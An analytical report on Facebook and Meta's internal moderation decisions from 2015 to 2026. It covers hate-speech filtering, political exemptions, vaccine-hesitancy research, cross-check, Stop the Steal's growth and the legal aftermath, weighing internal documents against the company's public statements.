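In December 2019 the WoW team was ready to present its solution. The software would automatically remove hate speech against only five groups: people who are Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or of more than one race. It would still delete direct threats against anybody, and users could still report other attacks for a moderator to review. The researchers hoped to add more groups once they had retrained the software.

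In February 2020, Joel Kaplan and other executives rejected the main part of the plan. They thought it protected too few groups, since the software would no longer automatically delete attacks on Mexicans or women. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might object because they regarded hate aimed at transgender people as an expression of opinion. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone said Kaplan was concerned about the hate speech that the software would stop removing, such as statements that women are inferior and contempt for multiracial people. The example about women fits the Post's account of the plan, but the one about multiracial people does not, because they were one of the five groups it protected.

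The executives accepted a smaller change. Engineers scored attacks by severity and labelled contempt for White people, men and Americans "low-sensitivity". Such comments still broke the rules, but the software no longer deleted them automatically. In December 2020, the Post said in its headline that Facebook would police anti-Black hate speech more aggressively. But the change completed by then had mainly reduced the policing of low-sensitivity comments, which was much less than the researchers had asked for.

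### What the civil rights auditors did not see

Meanwhile, outside auditors whom Facebook had hired in 2018 were examining its record on race. Their first findings on content, in 2019, included the excessive removal of posts about discrimination. In their final report, in July 2020, they called Facebook's policy decisions a "tremendous setback" for civil rights. Free Press' *'Hierarchy of Speech'* quotes another phrase from that report, "vexing and heartbreaking decisions".

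Laura Murphy, who led the audit, told Dwoskin and colleagues that Facebook had said it did not record which protected groups hate speech was aimed at. She did not allege bad intent, but she was concerned that the company had withheld such measurements from her team. Stone answered that Facebook had approached the audit with "transparency and openness". Facebook's statement to Murphy could have been true if the company did not record the target of every post and the researchers had worked from samples. But an auditor asking about race would surely have wanted the samples, and the document with the 90 per cent figure predates the final report by about three months.

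### Fewer automatic removals after 2025

Facebook rejected the WoW plan partly because it meant fewer automated removals, but the company later decided to reduce them in general. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, and that Meta would wait for users to report the rest. Meta would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. "It means we're going to catch less bad stuff," he said, according to the transcript from Tech Policy Press, but Meta would also take down fewer innocent people's posts. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that Meta loosened its hate-speech rules at the same time. The WoW researchers had also wanted software to put severe attacks first, but to keep looking for hate speech against the five groups.

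Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* that it had switched off some error-prone systems and raised the thresholds of others. The proactive rate, which is the share of content Meta acted on before users reported it, fell in a range of policy areas. Meta also reported half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, but Engadget noted in *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* that Meta did not explain the calculation. The number of mistakes would also halve if Meta removed half as many posts with the same error rate.

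The error rate seems to have improved somewhat. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, while its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts correct removals on Facebook at about 91 per cent by the middle of 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a more flattering figure, that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. As with the 94 per cent, the result depends on the denominator. Roughly one removal in eleven was a mistake, but Meta removes only a tiny share of posts.

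Meta says the prevalence of most violations has barely changed. That comparison is less reliable for hate speech. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, points out that the January update brought new definitions and thresholds. If the rules now permit an insult they used to forbid, views of it no longer count towards prevalence, even though people still see it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, avoided this problem by applying one standard to comments on the Facebook pages of 100 members of the House of Representatives. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that hateful comments rose from 6,900 in the six months before the change to more than 30,000 in the six months after. Total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the hateful share grew by about 70 per cent, from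 about 0.31 to 0.54 per cent, rather than quadrupling. The language models that classified the comments were about 79 per cent accurate, and Meta was recommending more political content at the same time. The result suggests that legislators' pages got nastier, but it does not show how much of the change came from weaker filters and how much from a bigger and perhaps angrier audience.

### The vaccine study and Murthy v. Missouri

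Facebook's research on vaccine hesitancy measured posts that its rules allowed. The company had banned false claims about coronavirus vaccines in December 2020, but a comment describing bad side effects may be true and still discourage others from getting vaccinated. Facebook's software tagged such comments "VH", for vaccine hesitancy. Dwoskin reported in March 2021 that 10 of the 638 segments of American users in the company's study contained half of all the hesitant content. In the most hesitant segment, 111 users had produced half of that segment's hesitant content. The researchers worried that harm from content within the rules "may be substantial", and found a large overlap between vaccine-hesitant and QAnon communities.

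The 111 people were responsible for half the vaccine-hesitant content in one segment, not on Facebook as a whole. That concentration is still remarkable, since segments could contain at least 3 million people, but a few enthusiasts write most of the posts on many subjects. Judging how unusual vaccines were would require the same figures for other subjects, such as gardening. The study also counted what people wrote, not how many people read it, and a prolific author may have hardly any readers.

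Even a large audience would not show that the posts changed minds. People who already distrust vaccines tend to seek each other out, which would produce the same clusters even if nobody persuaded anybody. To show persuasion, researchers would have to follow people's intentions over time and compare those who saw the posts with similar people who did not. The internal documents were suitably tentative, saying only that it was "possible" that QAnon was a cause of hesitancy. Facebook's spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the company was still developing its response.

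The White House took the story as evidence that Facebook had been withholding information. On the day it appeared, Rob Flaherty, the director of digital strategy, emailed Facebook a link with the subject line "You are hiding the ball". He and Andy Slavitt, an adviser on the pandemic, had been asking the company how much its platforms contributed to vaccine hesitancy. A week later, Facebook told Slavitt that it was reducing the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination without making false claims, including often-true content framed in an alarmist way.

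These emails became evidence in Murthy v. Missouri, in which Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users argued that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing lawful speech. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that the officials were likely to harm them in the future. It did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, treated Flaherty's emails about the Post's report as part of a campaign of coercion. The Court keeps a copy of Dwoskin's article among the web pages cited in the case. The article helps explain what officials were reacting to, whether or not the 111 users ever persuaded anyone.

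### Cross-check, hidden likes and research on teenagers

Facebook's public statements conflicted most clearly with its internal findings over cross-check, or XCheck, a programme that gave politicians and other prominent users an extra layer of review before Facebook enforced its rules against them. Stone defended it as a way to make accurate decisions about difficult content. But an internal report quoted by CBS News found that Facebook reviewed less than 10 per cent of the content concerned, so some people could break the rules without consequences. Another internal analysis, revealed by The Wall Street Journal and later reported by The Washington Post, called this a "breach of trust" and concluded that Facebook did "not actually do what we say we do publicly". Facebook had also wrongly said that cross-check applied to only a "small number of decisions", and later admitted to its Oversight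 Board that it should not have said so.

The evidence on teenagers is more ambiguous. A 2020 proposal called Project Daisy would have hidden the number of likes on Instagram and Facebook posts. It cited a 2018 survey in which 37 per cent of teenagers said one reason they had stopped posting was "stress or anxiety" about getting enough likes. The proposal indicates that staff sent it to Zuckerberg, so he was probably aware of the survey. In 2021 the company gave Instagram users, but not Facebook users, the option to hide likes.

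Facebook told the Post that a test of hidden likes had mixed results for well-being and that the survey "wasn't designed to test" whether Instagram causes harm. The test is better evidence on whether hiding likes helps, but the survey shows that many teenagers blamed likes for their stress, which was a good reason to run a test. Instagram relied on the same sort of evidence when it suited the company. In response to other leaked research, it cited struggling teenage girls who said that Instagram made them feel better on 11 of 12 issues.

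Courts have since examined what Meta disclosed about young users. In October 2025 a judge in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta ruled that the company could not use attorney–client privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers advised researchers to limit or block findings about harm to teenagers. The judge relied on an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud, but the ruling concerned evidence and was not a verdict that Meta had committed either. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, including by misleading people about the safety of its platforms, and set penalties of $375 million. Meta can be liable for misleading statements under such a law even if surveys like the one from 2018 do not prove that Instagram made teenagers ill.

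## How executives changed rules and safeguards

In December 2015 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, posted a video on Facebook calling for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. At a company-wide meeting, employees denounced the video as hate speech. Three former employees told Dwoskin, Timberg and Romm, for a June 2020 Washington Post story, that senior leaders and policy experts agreed, and that Mark Zuckerberg was disgusted and wanted to remove the video. Joel Kaplan, the company's most prominent Republican, helped talk him out of it.

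Monika Bickert sent her paper on the video to Kaplan and to Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer. It set out four choices: remove the video, make a one-time exception, exempt political discourse in general, or relax the rules for everyone. It also listed the bad publicity each might bring. Relaxing the rules would have permitted comments such as "Get the gays out of San Francisco", and Bickert expected people to ask whether Facebook would have given Hitler a platform. A general political exemption risked prompting many hateful imitations. The executives decided to consider newsworthiness when judging political posts. They did not write this into the rules, and for several years they applied it case by case.

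Facebook spokesman Tucker Bounds gave a different origin for the newsworthiness rule, saying the company added it in 2016 after moderators removed the Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. Kaplan announced the rule that October without discussing Trump's part in it. Both accounts can be true if executives used an unwritten exception for ten months and the photograph then prompted them to write one down. Bickert's recollection is harder to reconcile with the former employees' account. She said executives kept the video because they thought Trump was proposing an immigration policy in a newsworthy debate, rather than speaking about all Muslims. If so, it is unclear whether the video broke the rules. Her paper suggests that she thought it did, since Facebook needs no exception for a post that its rules allow.

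On 6 January 2021 an employee wrote on Facebook's internal message system that the company had found that the video broke its rules and "explicitly overrode the policy". The message may not independently confirm the Post's June 2020 story, because the employee could have learned this from the story itself.

Facebook widened the exception in September 2019, when Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, announced that fact-checkers would not evaluate politicians' claims and that most of the rules would not apply to politicians, unless their words risked violence or other real-world harm. More than 250 employees signed a petition against the decision. Facebook's research, using 2019 data, found that misinformation from politicians did more damage than misinformation from ordinary users.

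In May 2020 Trump wrote about the protests in Minnesota that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Facebook's Washington staff urged the White House to change or delete the post, and Trump and Zuckerberg spoke by phone about it. Facebook left it up. A month later, during an advertising boycott, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would label newsworthy posts that broke its rules, although the company said Trump's post would not have qualified. But in June 2020 Facebook did remove some of his campaign's advertisements because they contained Nazi symbolism, after an initial assessment had found no violation. One person familiar with the discussions said senior executives feared that leaving the advertisements up would look like pandering to Trump.

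### Project P and the conservative publishers

In December 2016 Facebook's security engineers presented Project P, an investigation into how false news had spread during that year's election, and highlighted dozens of pages that had peddled it. Kaplan and other senior leaders in Washington opposed closing the pages immediately, arguing that this would disproportionately affect conservatives. Facebook closed far fewer pages than the engineers had proposed while it developed a policy. The Post based this account on the recollections of people familiar with the company's thinking. They didn't say how many pages were left up, so it is impossible to estimate how much false news stayed up as a result.

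A year later Facebook was preparing the feed overhaul that favoured posts by friends and family. Kaplan asked whether it would hurt right-leaning publishers more than others. The data showed that it would, and the company had found that conservative outlets were posting more material that broke its rules. Kaplan then won changes that, in his view, made the effect more even-handed, according to three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retribution.

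A rule that treats every publisher the same will often affect one political side more than the other. Suppose that 10 of 100 conservative publishers and 5 of 100 liberal ones regularly break the rules. Demoting all 15 would affect twice as many conservatives as liberals. To equalise the effect, Facebook would have to spare five conservative publishers that had broken the rules or demote five liberal publishers that had not. Kaplan's objection would be stronger if the rules, or the people applying them, were biased. Republicans suspected such bias at a company with many liberals in its leadership, but the Post does not report that Kaplan produced evidence of it. Clegg replied to the story in more general terms, saying that social media had helped to open up politics and did not favour one side.

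### Censorship in Vietnam and voting information in Spanish

Dwoskin, Newmyer and Mahtani attributed two more decisions to Zuckerberg personally in their October 2021 story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted. In late 2020, Vietnam's Communist government demanded that Facebook censor dissidents or risk losing access to the country, where it earned more than $1 billion a year by Amnesty International's estimate. Zuckerberg decided to comply, according to three anonymous people familiar with the decision. In KUAF's *What Facebook's internal documents reveal about the company*, a radio host interviewing Newmyer attributed this account to internal documents, but the Post did not.

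Facebook's published figures confirm that censorship increased, from 834 blocked posts by Vietnamese users in the first half of 2020 to more than 2,200 in the second half. But the second-half count begins in July, months before the decision, so part of the increase may have preceded it.

Facebook said it complied to keep its services available to the millions of people who relied on them. Zuckerberg reportedly argued internally that going offline would do even more harm to free speech in Vietnam. His argument has merit, since dissidents can't use a blocked site, but it would also justify complying with almost any demand from a government able to block Facebook. Local activists told the Post that the authorities had gained near-total control over the platform. Government-led mass-reporting campaigns had also landed people in jail for mildly critical posts, according to the Post's documents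 and interviews.

For its account of the other decision, the Post had documents and an anonymous source familiar with the project. Before the 2020 election, Facebook built a voting information centre that explained how to register and how to become a poll worker. Staff at WhatsApp, the messaging service that Facebook owns, wanted a Spanish version that would send the information to millions of voters through a chatbot or an embedded link. Zuckerberg objected that this was not "politically neutral" or could make the company look partisan. WhatsApp ended up with a smaller service, which helped only people who knew about it and texted first. Through a partnership, users could text one chatbot about suspected misinformation and another, built by Vote.org, for voting information.

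The Post printed no specific answer from Facebook about the Spanish service. Dani Lever defended the company in general terms, saying it constantly makes difficult decisions and relies on advice from its teams and outside experts. Zuckerberg seems to have worried about how this particular service would look. He evidently did not object to helping people vote, since he and his wife gave $419.5 million to nonpartisan election projects in 2020, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025).

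### The election measures and the end of Civic Integrity

In 2019 the Civic Integrity team heard that Zuckerberg was becoming very worried about false positives, meaning legitimate posts restricted by mistake. According to one former employee, the company soon asked the team to estimate how many each project would produce. The request was reasonable on its own, because people who restrict posts should know how often they make this mistake. Another former employee complained that Civic Integrity had to justify its existence when other teams did not.

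For the 2020 election, Facebook introduced dozens of measures, many of which it had used in the 2018 midterms or in other countries. Administrators of groups with many strikes for violent or hateful content had to review posts before they appeared. Software slowed the spread of possible hate speech. Facebook also stopped recommending groups that tried to delegitimize the election and prevented existing groups from adopting names with the same aim.

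Timberg, Dwoskin and Albergotti reported in The Washington Post that Facebook cut group invitations from 100 to 30, but it is unclear exactly what this limit was. An internal report on the "Stop the Steal" movement, which BuzzFeed News published in April 2021, describes a temporary limit of 30 an hour on top of the daily cap of 100. The hourly limit applied only when users added new friends to certain new groups. If this is the measure the Post meant, it was weaker than a cut from 100 to 30 suggests, because someone sending 30 invitations an hour could still reach the daily cap in under three and a half hours.

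A few weeks after the election, Facebook began lifting the measures, as planned. It had dismantled many of them by mid-December, as Riley (2021) reported in *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection*. In early December it also broke up Civic Integrity, which had 300 people by Riley's count rather than 200. Guy Rosen presented the reorganisation as a sign of the team's success, but former employees told the Post that management had grown tired of the team's criticisms on the internal message system, which often leaked to the press. The timing was poor in either case, because Facebook was dispersing its election specialists while Trump was still contesting the result.

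### How Stop the Steal grew

The first Stop the Steal group appeared on election night. When Facebook removed it on 5 November, it had more than 360,000 members and was gaining tens of thousands an hour, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*. Its replacements soon made up almost all of Facebook's fastest-growing groups.

An internal task force later studied how the Stop the Steal groups had grown. In the top group, 137 "super-inviters" had each invited at least 500 people. Of these, 88 also administered other Stop the Steal groups, and 125 had probably disguised where they lived. Across the movement, 67 per cent of new members joined through an invitation, and 0.3 per cent of inviters sent 30 per cent of the invitations. If those invitations succeeded as often as anybody else's, the heaviest inviters brought in about a fifth of new members (30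 per cent of 67 per cent). The movement had energetic organisers, but it was also popular. A third of new members joined without an invitation, and most inviters asked fewer than ten people.

The task force called Facebook's enforcement "piecemeal". Staff had judged each group separately and acted only when it crossed a threshold, so they missed the connections between groups. Facebook's policies on coordinated behaviour were also a poor fit, because they focused on fake accounts and most of the administrators used their real identities.

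On 6 January, user reports of false news reached nearly 40,000 an hour. Rioters began entering the Capitol just after 2 p.m. Managers held emergency meetings later that day and approved further controls, including limits on how quickly certain videos could spread and demotions for posts that incited violence. Facebook suspended Trump for 24 hours that evening and indefinitely the next day.

Sandberg said at a live event in the following days that people had largely organised the events of 6 January on other platforms "that don't have our abilities to stop hate". A former executive who resigned shortly afterwards called her statement disingenuous. The internal report, which the task force circulated in March, does not compare Facebook with other platforms, so it cannot refute her claim that most of the organising happened elsewhere. It casts much more doubt on her claim about Facebook's abilities,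 because the task force described hateful groups multiplying faster than staff could deal with them. The task force also identified Amy Kremer, an administrator of the original Stop the Steal group, as an organiser of the rally that preceded the riot.

Some coverage overstated the report's findings. Michigan Public wrote that Facebook acknowledged in the report that the company "helped incite the Capitol Insurrection". In the full text from BuzzFeed News, those words describe the movements that grew on Facebook, not Facebook.

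### Would earlier action have changed the outcome?

Haugen and other former employees said Facebook lifted its safeguards too soon. Facebook replied that it lifted them only after problematic content had declined markedly, and that other measures stayed in place through 6 January, some into February. It blamed the Capitol attack on the rioters and those who encouraged them.

The order of events partly supports Facebook. The Stop the Steal groups were already growing very rapidly in the days after the November election, before the company began to withdraw its emergency measures, so lifting safeguards in December cannot explain that early growth. The limits on invitations stayed in place longer than many of the other measures, but the task force said the groups "were regardless able to grow substantially".

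In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist estimated that controls on deep reshares would reduce political misinformation in links by 25 per cent and halve it in photographs. Some integrity staff wanted to make the controls permanent. Facebook used them only temporarily, which could have helped false claims reach more people after the controls ended. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said the company limited their use because they slow harmless posts just as much as inflammatory ones.

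Facebook's defence is weakest for the last days before the riot. According to former employees and an internal document, the company tracked a rise in toxic content as 6 January approached. The document listed emergency measures that Facebook had "previously rolled back", but the Post gives no date for it, and it may have been a list of options from the day itself. Still, if Facebook had removed safeguards because its measurements improved, it should have restored them when the measurements got worse. Riley found that Facebook did not use its strongest controls until the violence had begun.

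The closest thing to a test of quicker action is the Patriot Party, a movement that competed with Stop the Steal and recruited its supporters. After closing some groups, Facebook limited the others that people rushed to join. The Patriot Party never grew as large as Stop the Steal, and the task force credited much of this to lessons from the earlier failure. But Facebook's staff were assessing their own work, and the Patriot Party also had fewer celebrity backers. The comparison is still decent evidence that quicker action could have kept Stop the Steal smaller on Facebook. It is little help in judging whether a crowd would have attacked the Capitol, since Trump was making the same claims himself and his supporters were also using other sites.

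### Kaplan and the rules of January 2025

Zuckerberg's power over these decisions was unusual for a company of this size. In 2021 he chaired the board and controlled 58 per cent of the voting shares, so other shareholders could not outvote him. In early January 2025 Kaplan was promoted to replace Clegg as Meta's top policy executive, and within days the company announced its largest changes to content rules since the aftermath of the 2016 election.

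Meta ended its programme of paying outside fact-checkers and replaced it with notes written by users, as X does. It allowed some previously banned statements about immigrants, women and transgender people, including claims that gay or transgender people are mentally ill. It also planned to show more political content and to move moderation teams from California to Texas. The same set of changes reduced automated enforcement.

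When Meta abandoned its whole fact-checking programme in 2025, Zuckerberg said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Alexios Mantzarlis, who had helped Meta set up the programme as founding director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told Platformer that they appeared biased because the right shares more misinformation. The disagreement was much the same as the one over Project P in 2016, although Facebook had then closed some of the pages its engineers identified.

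Kaplan defended the changes on Fox News, but that is weak evidence that he was responsible for them. Zuckerberg announced them himself, and Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg with prison the year before, said his threats were "probably" the reason. Platformer's fiercely critical article described the announcement as marketing to "an audience of one", meaning Trump. People who spoke to the Post in 2021 had used the same phrase about Zuckerberg. A Meta spokesman pointed out that complaints about excessive enforcement also came from the left, for example over the removal of posts supporting Palestinians.

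### What became of the SEC complaints

In 2021 Sean McKessy, the first chief of the SEC's whistleblower office, told the Post that Haugen's case could become a "poster child" for holding individual executives accountable. A lawyer writing for Thomson Reuters read the redacted complaints and doubted that they amounted to securities fraud. Whistleblower Network News reported that Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, would not discuss the allegations, citing whistleblower confidentiality.

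The complaints have had no known outcome. In its quarterly report for early 2026, Meta (2026) discloses that government investigations began in September 2021 over a former employee's allegations and that it has since received further requests. The company does not name the SEC there or mention a penalty or settlement. Newmyer called the SEC "a black box" in his radio interview, and the agency's silence could mean that an investigation is still open or that it was quietly dropped.

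Shareholders have made more progress in court. Ohio's attorney general sued in October 2021 on behalf of a state pension fund invested in the company, basing the complaint largely on Haugen's information, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety*. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed some claims but let others proceed, including those about content enforcement and users' well-being. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true.

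This suit is separate from the cases Meta lost in 2026 in New Mexico and in Los Angeles, where Meta and YouTube were held liable for fostering addiction, as Pascual (2026) reported in *We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents*. In February 2026 the shareholders filed a new complaint that revived their dismissed claims about Facebook's algorithms, and on 30 March Meta asked the court to dismiss it.
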